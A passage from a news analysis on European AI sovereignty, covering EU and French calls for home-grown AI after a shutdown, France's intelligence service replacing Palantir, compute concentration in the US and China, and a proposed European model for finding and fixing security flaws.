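Macron and the Commission see building more AI in Europe as the lasting answer. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Europe "must be able to act on its own terms", and Italian MEP Brando Benifei told Bertuzzi that the shutdown showed sovereignty "was never abstract". The German Marshall Fund expects a gradual shift, in which European systems handle sensitive security data while businesses keep using American ones. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it was replacing Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with a French supplier.

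An intelligence service has the best reason to accept this trade-off, because it may prefer a somewhat weaker model that no foreign company can monitor or switch off. The choice is harder for the power company, because independence could make it less safe if its attackers have the best American or Chinese model and it has a second-rate European one.

Building a first-rate model would take years and a great deal of money. According to The National Law Review, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and no other country produced more than eight notable models in 2025. European governments also disagree about how much to spend. Training a European model specifically to find and fix flaws would be a partial answer, and should cost far less than competing with Claude or GPT at everything. The model would probably still run on American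 chips, so an American export order could limit how many customers it served.
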